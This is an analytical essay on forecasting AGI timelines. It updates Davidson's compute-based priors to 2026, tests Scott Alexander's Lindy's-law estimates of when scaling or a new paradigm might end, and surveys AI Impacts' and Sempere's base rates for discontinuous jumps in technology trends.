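Davidson's count begins with the computing power that $1 bought in 1956. By 2020, the price of computing had fallen by a factor of 10¹¹, and OpenAI had spent around $4.6 million to train its language model GPT-3, using about 3 × 10²³ operations. The growth in computing power over those 64 years equals about 4,100 successive increases of 1%.

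For the years to 2036, he assumed the price would fall another hundredfold. In his conservative case, the largest run would cost $100 million, which would buy about 6.5 × 10²⁶ operations. The largest run would cost $100 billion in his aggressive case and $1 billion in his final central estimate.

Computing power has grown much faster than the conservative case assumed. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power behind leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. It lists xAI's Grok 4, released in 2025, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. Getting from GPT-3 to Grok 4 took about 750 trials in five years, or 97% of the roughly 770 that the conservative case allowed for the whole period to 2036. That is about 150 trials a year, while even the $100 billion case implied only about 90.

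Spending has passed the conservative figure too. According to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*, the most advanced models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train, and spending on large runs was growing 2.4-fold a year. In *The price of the frontier*, the writer Dror Poleg finds from Epoch AI's data up to July 2026 that the cost of the most expensive run has risen roughly tenfold since GPT-4 in 2023.

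The figure for Grok 4 is an estimate, and larger runs may exist. Developers often disclose so little that Epoch AI has to infer the computing power used to train a model from its benchmark scores. If an undisclosed run in 2026 reached 10²⁷ operations, it would add 70 failed trials to the 4,850 since 1956, which would hardly change the forecast.

### What the formula gives now

With X = 5, Davidson's inputs imply a chance of about 1/6,300 that the first 1% rise produces AGI. The 4,100 failures up to 2020 lowered this to 1/10,400, and 750 more have since lowered it to about 1/11,150. The next table applies all four of his computing-power methods to Grok 4. Its last two columns give the chance of AGI between Grok 4 and a larger run, measured by what Davidson expected the money to buy in 2036.

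| Method | Between GPT-3 and Grok 4 | From Grok 4 to a $1 billion run | From Grok 4 to a $100 billion run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| X = 5 | 7% | 2% | 6% |
| Even chance by 10²⁴ operations | 8% | 3% | 7% |
| Even chance by 10⁴¹, counting from 10²¹ | 13% | 4% | 11% |
| Probability spread evenly, 10²¹ to 10⁴¹ | 14% | 6% | 16% |
| Average | 10% | 4% | 10% |

The average chance of AGI between GPT-3 and Grok 4 was 10%, nearly the 11% that Davidson's conservative case gave for the 16 years to 2036. The forecasts also have long tails. The lifetime method gives a 50% chance of AGI at 10²⁴ operations, but only 53% at Grok 4's size, which is 500 times larger.

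In 2020, Davidson's central mixture of all three trial units gave a 7.5% chance of AGI by 2036, before rounding. The same mixture gives about 3% if there is no AGI by the end of 2026, Grok 4 is the largest run, and the number of researchers has kept growing by 11% a year. This assumes that the largest run will cost $1 billion by 2036. If the cost of the largest run grows 2.4-fold a year, it would rise from $500 million to $1 billion within a year and to $100 billion in about six, so $100 billion is now a better guide. With that figure, the chance of AGI by 2036 is just under 5%.

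Growth can't continue at fivefold a year until 2036, though. Ten more years at that rate would take the largest run to about 5 × 10³³ operations, which would cost some $750 trillion at Davidson's 2036 price, several times the world's yearly output. About a third of the growth since 2018 has come from longer training runs, and Epoch AI warns that growth could slow after 2027 if runs stop getting longer, unless developers compensate with more chips.

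The largest run may also be the wrong thing to count. GPT-5's final training run used less computing power than GPT-4.5's, so it adds no trials to Davidson's count. But Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 probably took more computing power to develop than GPT-4.5 once experiments are included, since OpenAI's projected spending on computing for research rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. Davidson would have preferred to count the total computing power used in development. By that measure, spending growth of this size would add about 60 trials in one year, even if chips had not become cheaper.

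### When progress attracts the money

Suppose two hermits at the end of 2026 have heard no news of AGI. One is told that the largest training run is still GPT-3's, and the other that the largest is now more than a thousand times the size of GPT-3's. With X = 5, the formula gives the first hermit a 1/10,400 chance that the next 1% rise produces AGI and the second a 1/11,150 chance, because more trials have failed. The second hermit expects more trials each year, but each has a lower chance of producing AGI.

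Most people would conclude the opposite about the trials themselves, because companies don't usually spend a hundred times as much on something that isn't working. The second hermit therefore has reason to think that AI made good progress after GPT-3. The number of researchers is similar evidence, because people join fields that are getting results. Davidson admits in an appendix that none of his research-based trial units allows for this, and that "further research is evidence that previous research made good progress". He also says that a $100 billion run is plausible only if earlier investment has paid off. But his formulas treat the size of the run as a given that affects only the number of trials.

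This omission can matter more than the failures the formulas count. Suppose a forecaster in 2020 gave equal weight to X = 1, meaning that computing power matters a great deal, and X = 10, meaning that it matters very little. The 750 failures since then lower the weight on X = 1 from 50% to 48%. If investors were twice as likely to pay for a run of Grok 4's size when X = 1 as when X = 10, the weight rises to 65% instead, and the chance of AGI between Grok 4 and a $100 billion run rises from 7.1% to 8.2%. The factor of two is only an illustration, and the hermit would have trouble estimating the real one, since companies also spend more because rivals do or because investors are overexcited.

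The evidence can also point the other way, because disappointing results reduce spending on the next run. *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article in the AI newsletter Transformer, reports that many people found GPT-4.5 disappointing when OpenAI released it in February 2025. Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch AI, believes that OpenAI itself thought the model was worse at coding than a smaller one from its rival Anthropic. Each earlier GPT model had been about a hundred times larger than the last. On that trend, GPT-5 would have needed 10²⁷ operations for pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, but OpenAI made it smaller.

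## Alexander's 2026 forecast of the next AI paradigm

In May 2026, Scott Alexander published two essays on Astral Codex Ten challenging the prediction that AI progress is about to level off, which disappointment with a model like GPT-4.5 can prompt. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* estimates how long the present trend will last. *New Paradigms Won't Save You* estimates how long people will wait for the next big method if the present one can't reach AGI. Alexander's forecast uses only Lindy's law and a date, fewer than the four inputs Davidson used.

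### A seven-year-old trend

Alexander agrees that every exponential trend eventually becomes a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that is exponential at first and flat at the end. He objects only to people who assume that the curve is about to flatten. United Nations demographers kept forecasting that falling birth rates would level off, and the rates kept falling. The *World Energy Outlook* made the same mistake about the growth of solar power. In early 2026, a team from the Wharton business school fitted curves to the AI evaluator METR's graph of the length of tasks that AI models can complete, and the next model released exceeded their forecast. Alexander picked these cases because the forecasters were wrong, so the cases show that people sometimes predict the flattening too early, but not how often.

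Alexander thinks the best forecasts come from understanding the process, as with an epidemic whose rate of spread is known. For people who treat AI as a mystery, he defaults to Lindy's law. Most people date the "scaling era" from 2019, so in 2026 it was seven years old and he expected it to last about seven more. The chance that it lasts at least two more years is 7/(7+2), or 78%, so he gives a 22% chance that it ends sooner.

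Alexander describes the seven years both as an average and as a median. The 22% fits only the median, because it comes from a Pareto distribution with α = 1, which has no finite average. If seven years were the average, α would have to be 2, and the chance of the trend ending within two years would be 1 − (7/9)², or about 40%.

Alexander wonders about the Pareto assumption: "what does this even mean in the case of AI? I don't know". Under Ord's derivation, it can mean that the trend has some fixed yearly chance of ending and the forecaster has no idea how large that chance is. That is hard to believe of computing power, because forecasters know roughly what it costs and that it can't keep growing fivefold a year for another decade. The formula gives the trend a 41% chance of lasting that long. But Alexander's trend is in what AI can do, and better algorithms could sustain that for a while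 after spending slows.

The estimate also depends on the start date. Counting from GPT-1, which Alexander also mentions and places in 2017, lowers the 22% to 18%. In a reply in the comments on the second essay, he also appears to have written that scaling seemed to stall briefly around 2024. If that stall counts as the last change in the trend, the chance of another within two years is 50%.

A trend can also change by speeding up. In November 2025, Ryan Greenblatt wrote in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* that automating AI research would likely speed up progress massively one day, but only at a level of capability that was still some way off. Alexander's rule is about when a trend "changes shape", which includes getting steeper as well as flattening. The sceptics he was answering were only thinking of flattening, so his 22% is, if anything, too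 high as an estimate of the chance of stagnation.

### Two geysers

Alexander uses two geysers to explain why Lindy's law is a sensible default. According to their signs, one last erupted 100,000 years ago and the other ten minutes ago. For the first to erupt within the hour, someone walking past at a random time would have to arrive in the last hour of a wait of nearly 877 million hours, which is very unlikely. Alexander calls the chance that the second erupts within the hour "pretty high", and the formula gives 60/(10+60), or 86%. For each geyser, the median remaining wait equals the time since its last eruption.

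The walker knows nothing else about geysers and came by for reasons unrelated to the eruptions, which is the assumption behind Gott's Berlin Wall forecast. People who write about AI paradigms don't fit this assumption, because developments in AI influence when they write. A commenter at Astral Codex Ten pointed out that five minutes after GPT-1's release, the rule would have predicted another paradigm within five minutes.

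Another, simpler problem is that the walker knows only when the geyser last erupted. A sign listing its last six eruptions would be much more useful, and Alexander has a comparable list for AI.

### Nine years and sixteen

Alexander's list starts with neural networks in the 1950s, followed by the multi-layer perceptron, a network with layers between its input and its output, in 1967. Modern deep learning comes in 2010, the transformer and large language models (LLMs) in 2017, chatbots trained on human feedback in 2022, and models trained to reason at length in 2024. Alexander treats these as branching points on a family tree. Today's chatbots all share a recent ancestor, and he asks how far back AGI will branch off.

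Alexander cites two sceptics from opposite sides of the debate about deep learning. According to him, Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, thinks the first AGIs may use it but won't be LLMs. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of the field, expects them to combine deep learning with something else. Someone who agrees with LeCun is waiting for an advance about as big as the transformer, while someone closer to Marcus may be waiting for one as big as deep learning itself.

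The transformer was nine years old in 2026, so Lindy's law gives a median wait of nine years for another. The chance of one arriving within s years is s/(T+s), where T is the current method's age, so it reaches 25% at s = T/3, or three years. Deep learning's sixteen years give a median of sixteen and a 25% chance within five years and four months, which Alexander rounds to five years. He warns against halving the median to get the 25% date, which would give four and a half years for the transformer. Even a constant yearly chance with a nine-year median would reach 25% in 3.7 years. Lindy's law reaches it sooner because it gives some weight to the possibility that such methods come along often.

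Alexander concludes that people who think AGI needs a new paradigm should still give that paradigm a 25% chance of arriving within three to five years, about when people who think LLMs are enough expect AGI. If the rule holds, needing a new paradigm is no reason to place AGI in the indefinite future. But he leaves out that the same rule gives a 25% chance of waiting more than 27 years for an advance like the transformer and more than 48 for one like deep learning.

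The argument also assumes that the next method as important as the transformer will be the one AGI needs, which may not be true. If each such method has an even chance of being the right one, the chance of waiting more than s years for the right one is T/(T+s/2). The chance of finding it within three years then drops from 25% to 14%, and the median wait doubles to 18 years. Alexander doesn't discuss this, but he does discuss the delay between inventing a method and using it fully. He argues that this delay would be short next time because the big AI companies already have enough computing power to train models the size of a human brain.

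### Choosing the landmark

Alexander applies the rule to two of his six landmarks. The table applies it to all six, counting neural networks from 1956. The other four rows and the last column are not his calculations.

| Another advance as big as | Median wait | 25% chance within | Chance within three years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neural networks (1950s) | 70 years | 23 years | 4% |
| Multi-layer perceptron (1967) | 59 years | 20 years | 5% |
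| Deep learning (2010) | 16 years | 5 years 4 months | 16% |
| The transformer (2017) | 9 years | 3 years | 25% |
| Chatbots (2022) | 4 years | 16 months | 43% |
| Reasoning models (2024) | 2 years | 8 months | 60% |

The chance of a new paradigm within three years can range from 4% to 60%, depending on how big a paradigm the forecaster has in mind. This is a problem because size and age aren't separate facts about each landmark on a family tree drawn backwards from today's LLMs. The branches nearest the root are always both the oldest and the most fundamental, so the rule has to give longer waits for bigger advances, whatever the real pace of discovery.

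The list also omits paradigms that died out, such as symbolic AI, which tried to build intelligence from explicit rules and symbols. It peaked in the mid-1970s, and its expert systems became a commercial business before collapsing in the 1980s. Researchers of the time would surely have counted it as a paradigm and measured the wait for the next one from it. One reader, who trained in computational linguistics in the 1970s, noted that the list also misses the start of vector semantics in the mid-1960s. Gerard Salton at Cornell was then turning the abstracts of documents into word vectors so that a computer could match them to a query.

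Other readers wanted to add backpropagation, the method for working out how to adjust a network's connections after a mistake. Researchers invented it independently several times before a 1986 paper in *Nature* made it widely known, and LeCun used it in 1989 to read handwritten digits. Some readers preferred to date deep learning from 2012, when the image-recognition network AlexNet showed what graphics chips could do, and one suggested 2015. Moving deep learning from 2010 to 2012 only shortens the median wait from 16 years to 14. A two-year shift matters more for recent dates, because it is a larger share of a short gap.

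### Forty years in 2007, one year in 2011

One reader tried the rule on earlier dates. In 2007 the latest landmark on Alexander's list was the 1967 perceptron, so the rule would have predicted a 40-year wait, but deep learning arrived three years later. In 2011 it would have predicted another breakthrough the next year. If the list had included backpropagation, the 2007 forecast would have been 21 years, which is closer but still far off.

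In a reply that appears to be by Alexander, the stated aim is to estimate the average time between paradigm-shifting breakthroughs, giving more weight to recent ones because conditions may have changed. This aim is reasonable, but Lindy's law doesn't estimate that average, because its formula, T/(T+s), uses the time since the last breakthrough and ignores all the earlier gaps.

Another reader found it strange that the predicted date moves later as time passes. Someone who correctly predicts in 2025 that transformers have eight years left would use the same rule in 2032 to predict another fifteen, just before transformers become obsolete. Others answered that the date should move later for anyone who doesn't know the rate, such as a video-game player fighting enemies for an item without knowing how often they drop it. The reader accepted this for a player who doesn't know the rate, but replied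 that AI forecasters know about past innovations and can see them speeding up. Someone who has waited 17 minutes for a bus that comes every 20 should expect it soon.

### Estimating a rate

The obvious remedy is to use the whole list. Sevilla and Erdil's time-invariant version of Laplace's rule handled the case of no events, and they also show how to forecast from several. They assume that events arrive at random at an unknown average rate λ, and they start from a scale-free prior that weights each rate in proportion to 1/λ, as Gott's prior does for durations.

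The probability of seeing r events in T years is proportional to λʳe^(−λT). Multiplying by the prior leaves λʳ⁻¹e^(−λT), and the chance of no event in the next s years, for a given λ, is e^(−λs). Averaging that over the updated weights gives

(T/(T+s))ʳ

Each past event adds another factor of T/(T+s), so the chance of another stretch without events falls as the number of past events rises. With no past events, the formula breaks down and gives a 100% chance that none will occur. Sevilla and Erdil fix this by adding one virtual success, which restores the factor T/(T+s). Alexander's forecast for the transformer therefore amounts to applying the formula to nine years with no actual events and one virtual success.

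The formula gives two very different answers for Alexander's landmarks, neither of which is his own. Deep learning and the transformer are two events in the 70 years since 1956, so the chance of another within three years is 1 − (70/73)², or 8%. The transformer, chatbots and reasoning models are three events in the 16 years after 2010, so the chance is 1 − (16/19)³, or 40%.

The difference between 8% and 40% has two causes. One calculation starts in 1956 and the other in 2010, and the later one also counts smaller events. Separating them gives four forecasts for the next three years:

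| Events counted | Counting from 1956 | Counting from 2010 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Deep learning and the transformer | 8% (two events) | 16% (one event) |
| Every landmark on the list after the start date | 19% (five events) | 40% (three events) |

Starting in 2010 leaves deep learning out of the count, since deep learning is the reason the forecaster chose that date. Sevilla and Erdil recommend adding the virtual success even when there are real events, so that one event gives a different forecast from none. Adding it raises the forecasts in the 1956 column to 12% and 22%, and those in the 2010 column to 29% and 50%.

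Both start dates can bias the estimate. The long record includes decades when AI had few researchers and, by current standards, almost no computing power. The short one starts with a boom, so it leaves out the slow years that might return. For an advance as big as the transformer, the short record gives 16% or 29%, depending on the virtual success, and Alexander's 25% lies between them. The rate calculation therefore partly supports his headline number, but not the precision of "three years". It doesn't support treating the 60% from 2024 as a forecast of the same kind of event.

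Omissions from the list change the result most when the long record is used. If the perceptron and backpropagation were as important as the transformer, four such events have occurred since 1956, and the 8% rises to 15%.

### Recognised late

A bigger problem for all these counts is that nobody knows yet what the latest landmark is. One reader recalled dropping out of an AI PhD in 2016, four years after AlexNet, because deep learning looked like a fad.

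Suppose people take five years to recognise a method as important as the transformer, as they did with the transformer itself. In 2026, forecasters would then know only that no such method was invented between 2017 and 2021, which gives them four empty years instead of nine. The chance that someone has already invented the next one is 1 − T/(T+s) = 5/9, or 56%. The chance that people will recognise such a method within the next three years is 3/7, or 43%, compared with Alexander's 25%. Counting from ChatGPT's release in 2022 also gives 43%, because it moves every date by five years.

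It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake and count minor advances as landmarks. Training on human feedback is on the list partly because it is recent, and a historian writing in 2060 might treat chatbots and reasoning models as refinements of the transformer. Without those two, the 40% in the table falls to 16%. Counting minor recent advances also weakens the reader's argument that innovations are speeding up. The gaps between Alexander's landmarks shrink from 43 years to seven, five and two, but a list that includes small recent advances and omits small old ones would show shrinking gaps even if the pace had never changed.

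### More researchers and harder ideas

Alexander expects readers to object that the easy discoveries come first, so the next paradigm should take longer than the last. He answers that fields also gain researchers as they age, and that the two effects usually cancel, so the time between advances stays roughly constant. *Is Science Slowing Down?* (2018), from his earlier blog Slate Star Codex, describes the same balance and gives the example of transistors. The number of transistors on a chip had grown by about 35% a year since 1971, but the number of people working on them had grown eighteenfold, so the average researcher contributed about an eighteenth as much.

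Alexander writes that the number of AI researchers has grown at a pace unprecedented for a scientific field, and that it will grow even faster once AI systems do research themselves. He therefore expects AI breakthroughs to come sooner than Lindy's law predicts, and calls the law "a useful upper bound" on the wait.

Growth in the number of researchers shortens the wait only if it speeds up, because the nine-year figure already reflects the field's rapid growth since the transformer. The effect is easy to calculate with Davidson's preferred trial, a 1% rise in total researcher-years. If the field has always grown by 11% a year and continues to do so, trials arrive at a steady rate and the median wait for another transformer is still nine years. If growth doubles to 22%, the median falls to about seven years. If the number of researchers stops growing, the median rises to fifteen years, and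 Lindy's law is no longer an upper bound.

A forecaster who thinks ideas are not getting harder to find would count raw researcher-years, which gives a median of about four and a half years at 11% growth. So Alexander's bound holds if research effort speeds up or ideas stay equally easy to find, but his own transistor example is evidence that ideas get harder to find.

Alexander's best reason to expect a speed-up is AI research done by AI, but Greenblatt estimated that automation making engineers ten times as fast might make AI progress only about 70% faster. If the search for paradigms sped up by the same amount, the nine years would shrink to a little over five.

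Greenblatt also gives a reason to expect big breakthroughs to become rarer as the field grows. If a year's progress is the sum of many independent contributions, a hundred times as many contributions make its relative variation ten times smaller, so a single idea is less likely to push progress far above its trend. But he notes that research results may be heavy-tailed, meaning that a few ideas matter vastly more than the rest, in which case adding contributions smooths the total much less. Alexander and Redwood Research can both be right, since new methods could arrive more often in a bigger field while each one disturbs the trend less.

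### Other counts of breakthroughs

Greenblatt used his own count to test a forecast by Anthropic, which expected AI systems to match Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines by late 2026 or early 2027. He thought this would probably require a trend-breaking algorithmic breakthrough. He estimated that such breakthroughs, at least for automating software engineering, happen closer to once every ten years than once every couple of years. At one every ten years, the chance of one in the 18 months to April 2027 is about 14%. He gave Anthropic's forecast a 6% chance of coming true, which fits his view that a breakthrough usually takes time to spread through AI systems.

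A rate of one every ten years gives a 26% chance within three years, almost the same as Alexander's 25% for another transformer. The agreement is partly luck, because Greenblatt counts jumps in what AI can do, while Alexander counts new designs whether or not they caused such jumps.

Tamay Besiroglu counted new abilities instead in an April 2025 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, where he appeared with Ege Erdil, co-author of the time-invariant rule. He said that over about ten years AI had mastered complex games, then language, then perhaps abstract reasoning, coding and mathematics, or roughly one big "unlock" every three years. If unlocks arrive at a constant rate of one every three years, the chance of another within three years is 63%.

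Besiroglu also noted that computing power had grown by nine or ten orders of magnitude over the same decade, or about three for every unlock. A forecaster who thinks computing power causes the unlocks should count orders of magnitude instead of years. Epoch AI estimates that computing power grows fivefold a year, which adds about two orders of magnitude in three years. The 63% probability then falls to 48%, because computing power has been growing more slowly than it did over the decade he described.

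The Median Group, a small research organisation, built an interactive forecast on a longer list of past discoveries. According to *New version of the Median Group's interactive AI timelines model*, the model assumes that AI progresses by accumulating insights, meaning advances in understanding that improve AI without using more resources. The user guesses what share of the necessary insights researchers have already found, and the model calculates how long the rest will take. Epoch AI's comparison of AGI forecasts includes an insights-based model alongside Cotra's forecast, which has a median of 2052, and Davidson's, which has a median after 2100.

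Alexander's list of past insights gives a pace, but a forecast also depends heavily on a guess at how many are left. If the five landmarks after 1956 are five-sixths of what AGI needs, one more is missing, and it would take about five years at the pace since 2010. If they are only half, the other five would take about 27 years at that pace and 70 years at the pace since 1956.

### How far back does the path fork?

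People who expect a new paradigm disagree about how much of the present technology it will replace, and under Lindy's law that disagreement changes the forecast by decades. Readers of Alexander's essay raised the work of Steven Byrnes, who argues that a system trained to imitate people can't become a continual learner, one that keeps updating what it knows from experience. According to one reader, Byrnes also believes that no later stage of training could turn an LLM into one.

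If Byrnes is right, the path to AGI forks off early. One reader dated the fork to before about 1986, arguing that since backpropagation, these networks have been trained first and then used. For a method that replaces something 40 years old, the rule gives a median wait of 40 years and a 7% chance of arrival within three. Other readers thought that companies could already let models learn on the job, but don't because each customer would need a separate copy and would have to start again with every new release. Continual learning would then be an addition to existing models, more like the reasoning training of 2024, and the rule would give it a 60% chance of arriving within three years. The rule doesn't show which figure is right, because that depends on a technical question about LLMs.

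Marcus's position is also hard to place on the tree. The reader trained in computational linguistics takes his "something else" to be symbolic AI. This reader reports that Marcus wrote a paper with Douglas Lenat on linking an LLM to the system built by Lenat's decades-long project to put common sense into symbolic form. Another reader thought the missing symbolic part was ordinary software around a model, such as memory and the ability to run code, and that engineers had built most of it within a couple of years.

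A lack of funding may also hold back a new paradigm. One reader argued that LLMs attract nearly all the investment, so a rival method would have to reach the level of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, in universities before anyone paid to scale it up. Alexander agreed that universities were the likelier source, but thought venture capitalists would fund almost anything new. Another reader said that LeCun and three other prominent researchers had each raised more than a billion dollars for start-ups not based on LLMs, though someone else doubted that several of the start-ups fit that description.

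Alexander thinks the big companies won't risk a new paradigm while LLMs still turn computing power into results. If scaling stalls, he expects a few months of confusion while they try the proposals they already have, and then renewed progress. A reader thought the companies would have longer, a year or more, because they could keep improving an existing model through further training after new ones stopped getting better.

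If this is right, the nine years since the transformer are weak evidence about how hard its successor is to find, since the companies with the most computing power weren't seriously looking. It also links the forecasts in the two essays. By the rule in the first essay, a trend that was seven years old in 2026 has a 30% chance of ending by 2029. If companies adopt a new paradigm only after a stall, a 25% chance of a new paradigm by 2029 requires five out of six of those stalls to produce a replacement by then.

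## Discontinuities in past technology trends

Alexander dated new methods but did not ask whether measured progress jumped when they arrived. The research group AI Impacts asked that question about other technologies, such as ships, bridges, bombs and chess programs, to get a baseline for how likely AI is to leap ahead on the way to human-level ability. Unlike an ignorance prior, this baseline comes from historical records, but the forecaster still has to decide which records to count.

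### How a jump becomes a number of years

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially revised in 2020) covers 38 trends in 21 areas of technology. The researchers searched for inventions that might have caused a jump, asked other people for suggestions, and then chose measures that should show the jump. For Eli Whitney's cotton gin, which removes the seeds from cotton, one measure was the weight of cotton a person could clean in a day.

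At each new data point, the researchers extended the earlier trend, usually as a straight line or an exponential, and calculated how long the old pace would have taken to reach the new value. The size of the jump is that time minus the time that actually passed. Suppose a measure stood at 600 five years ago and was rising by 2 a year, and an invention now takes it to 800. The 200-unit increase would have taken 100 years at the old pace but took five, so the jump is 95 years.

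AI Impacts ignored jumps equal to less than ten years of progress at the earlier rate and called those of at least a hundred years "large". It called a jump "robust" if it judged, subjectively, that the earlier trend was clear enough to put the new point well outside any plausible continuation.

| | All jumps | Robust jumps only |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Jumps of at least 10 years | 88 | 20 |
| Jumps of at least 100 years | 39 | 14 |
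| Trends with a jump of at least 10 years | 20 of 38 | 16 of 38 |
| Trends with a jump of at least 100 years | 15 of 38 | 12 of 38 |

One invention can cause jumps in several measures, so the 88 jumps came from only 63 events, and the 14 large, robust ones came from ten. Those ten include the Pyramid of Djoser, the first two transatlantic telegraph cables and the first intercontinental missile.

Twelve of 38 trends is 32%, but the researchers picked trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so AI Impacts treats its figures as a loose upper bound for technology in general.

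### Nuclear weapons and a fast aeroplane

One of the ten events was the nuclear bomb. An explosive's relative effectiveness is the number of kilograms of TNT needed to match one kilogram of it. Katja Grace's 2020 summary of the project, *Discontinuous progress in history*, reports that relative effectiveness rose from about 0.5 to about 2 in a thousand years. The Nagasaki bomb of 1945 reached about 4,500.

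The rise from 0.5 to 2 was two doublings, or one every 500 years. The rise from 2 to 4,500 was about 11 more, which would have taken some 5,600 years at the old pace. AI Impacts puts the jump at about 7,000 years. Both figures assume exponential progress, whereas a straight line through the same two early values rises by 0.0015 a year and would have taken three million years to reach 4,500. The jump is very large either way, but its size in years depends on which curve is fitted to the earlier values.

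Whether a technology shows a discontinuity also depends on the measure. AI Impacts found no clear sign that nuclear weapons made explosions cheaper, although the evidence on cost was weak. Grace lists several features that may explain the jump in explosive power. Fission was a newly discovered source of energy, and the Manhattan Project spent about $23 billion in 2018 dollars to put it to use. By the time scientists realised that such a bomb was possible, it was already worth building on a huge scale. A chain reaction also needs a minimum mass of fissile material.

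Airspeed is a more ordinary case. Between 1903 and 1976, the record made one jump equal to more than ten years of progress at the previous rate, when the Fairey Delta 2, a British research aircraft, set a new record in 1956. The record had been rising by 16 mph a year, and the aircraft raised it by about 300 mph, or 19 years of progress. Afterwards the record rose by 129 mph a year, and at that rate a 300 mph increase would have taken a little over two years.

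Neither of the two AI trends in the study had a jump worth ten or more years of progress. Ratings of the best chess program rose smoothly from 1984 to 2018, except for a point in 2008 that was four years ahead of the trend. AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network, was a few years ahead of its trend, though that trend was based on only two years of earlier data.

Some jumps were foreseeable. Ships held the speed record for crossing the Atlantic until 1919, when the first non-stop flight crossed about four times as fast as the quickest liner. Aeroplanes had been getting faster for years, but this did not affect the record until one could fly 1,600 miles without landing. Someone following the range of aeroplanes could have seen the jump coming, even though it would have surprised anyone who knew only the Atlantic record. Grace makes the same point about missiles. Davidson's hermit is like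 the person who knew only the Atlantic record.

### Fifty technologies from Wikipedia

Nuño Sempere, a forecaster, tried to avoid the bias in AI Impacts' selection by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list of histories, reasoning that its editors hadn't chosen them for their jumps. He read about each one, mostly on Wikipedia, and judged whether its progress had ever jumped. He thought that progress had jumped in 19, might have in 13 and probably hadn't in 18. He rated the jumps in 12 technologies, 24% of the sample, as big. These include aviation, printing, aluminium, radar and the polymerase chain reaction, a method of copying DNA.

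Sempere brought this figure into a 2021 debate between the AI safety researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects AI to advance abruptly, and Paul Christiano, who expects gradual progress. The participants kept mentioning 5% as the chance of a big discontinuity, and Sempere objected that his base rate was much higher.

A participant replied that 24% was reasonable for a big jump at some point in a field's history, but that facts specific to AI lowered the estimate to well under 5%, before allowing for the chance of being wrong about those facts. Christiano expected few jumps because, in an industry as big as machine learning, so many people are looking for improvements that small ideas rarely have big effects. Yudkowsky agreed that advances often take a lot of work, but thought that 20 or 200 people sometimes do enough of it before others capture most of the benefit. Sempere's sample mixes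 industries of every size, so it can't settle this disagreement.

### Why 24% and 32% measure different things

Sempere's 24% and AI Impacts' 32% count different things. Sempere relied on his own impression of whether a technology as a whole had a "big" jump, whereas AI Impacts counted a technology as having a "large and robust" one only if data showed a jump of at least a hundred years. An AI Impacts researcher found eight technologies that both projects had examined. Sempere had marked seven of them as plausibly having had a big jump, and AI Impacts had confirmed three. If three sevenths of Sempere's 12 big jumps would pass the stricter test, about 10% of his sample qualifies. Sempere guessed that a third would pass, which gives 8%. On a like-for-like definition, the gap between his sample and the debaters' 5% is much smaller than he suggested.

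Sempere also suspected that broad fields such as robotics would have more jumps than narrow ones such as condoms, because they contain more technologies. He divided his sample this way and found big jumps in 24% of each group.

The choice of measure caused some of the other differences. Sempere counted printing as a big jump. AI Impacts found that book prices fell sharply after the printing press, but that they seem to have fallen by a similar amount when paper replaced parchment, so the later fall wasn't clearly unusual. The press had a clearer effect on the growth of book production, whose doubling time fell from 104 years to 43. Sempere also thought the type of transistor that made integrated circuits possible might have been a big jump. His critics answered that it was at first slower and less reliable than the alternatives, and that computations per dollar kept growing at nearly the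 same rate when it appeared.

The size of a discontinuity can depend heavily on the shape of the expected curve. The *Great Eastern*, which first sailed in the 1850s, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. It was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend, but only 11 to 13 years ahead of a hyperbolic curve, which fits the growth of British warships better.

One critic thought this made the question nearly useless, because anyone who searches enough records in hindsight can find a measure that rose smoothly. Coronavirus cases followed a smooth curve, yet most people felt that the pandemic arrived suddenly. The critic would rather ask how sudden a change was for the people who had to react to it. That question is useful for governments, but there is no base rate for that kind of suddenness.

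### From a share of trends to a chance per year

A forecaster needs to know how likely a jump is in a given year. If a share p of trends jumped while researchers watched them for W years, and the chance was the same every year, the yearly chance h satisfies

(1−h)^W = 1−p

Sempere's dates allow a rough estimate of W. Excluding printing, his big jumps came on average 88 years after 1750 or the technology's start, whichever was later. From this he estimated a yearly chance of about 1% for technologies that jump at all. He then multiplied this by a 10% share of technologies with a large, robust jump to get 0.1% a year.

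But the 88 years are an average over only the technologies that jumped, which leaves out the long records of those that didn't. If a jump is equally likely at any time, the jumps that happen come on average about halfway through the period, so 88 years suggests a W of about 180 years. Eleven jumps among 50 technologies is 22%, which the formula converts to a 0.14% chance of a big jump per year. Large and robust jumps are a third as common, which gives about 0.05% per year.

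Grace's average annual rate of large robust jumps is 0.1% per trend, or 0.2% among trends that had at least one. Pooling every year of every trend gives about 0.02%, because some records include thousands of early years with very little data. The next table applies these rates to AI, and its last column assumes that the twenty measures jump independently.

| Source of the rate | Chance per year | One AI measure in ten years | Any of twenty in ten years |
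| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI Impacts, all years pooled | 0.02% | 0.2% | 4% |
| Sempere, large and robust jumps | 0.05% | 0.5% | 10% |
| AI Impacts, average trend | 0.1% | 1% | 18% |
| Sempere, big jumps | 0.14% | 1.4% | 24% |
| AI Impacts, trends with at least one jump | 0.2% | 2% | 33% |

AI measures tend to move together, since one better model can raise twenty scores. If they always jumped together, the figures in the last column would fall to those in the column before it. The jump may also be in an unimportant measure. Product features such as ship size averaged 4.6 jumps per trend, counting non-robust ones, against 0.7 for all other measures. The 18% chance of a jump somewhere among twenty benchmarks is therefore not the chance of a breakthrough.

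The choice of trial unit matters here too. Grace also reports that 1.4% of new data points in a trend were large robust jumps. An AI measure that gets five new data points a year would then have a 51% chance of such a jump within ten years, against 1% when the forecaster counts years. The 51% is surely too high, because a model released two months after the last one has had little time to improve on it by a large margin. But both figures come from the same records, which give no basis for choosing the unit that suits AI.

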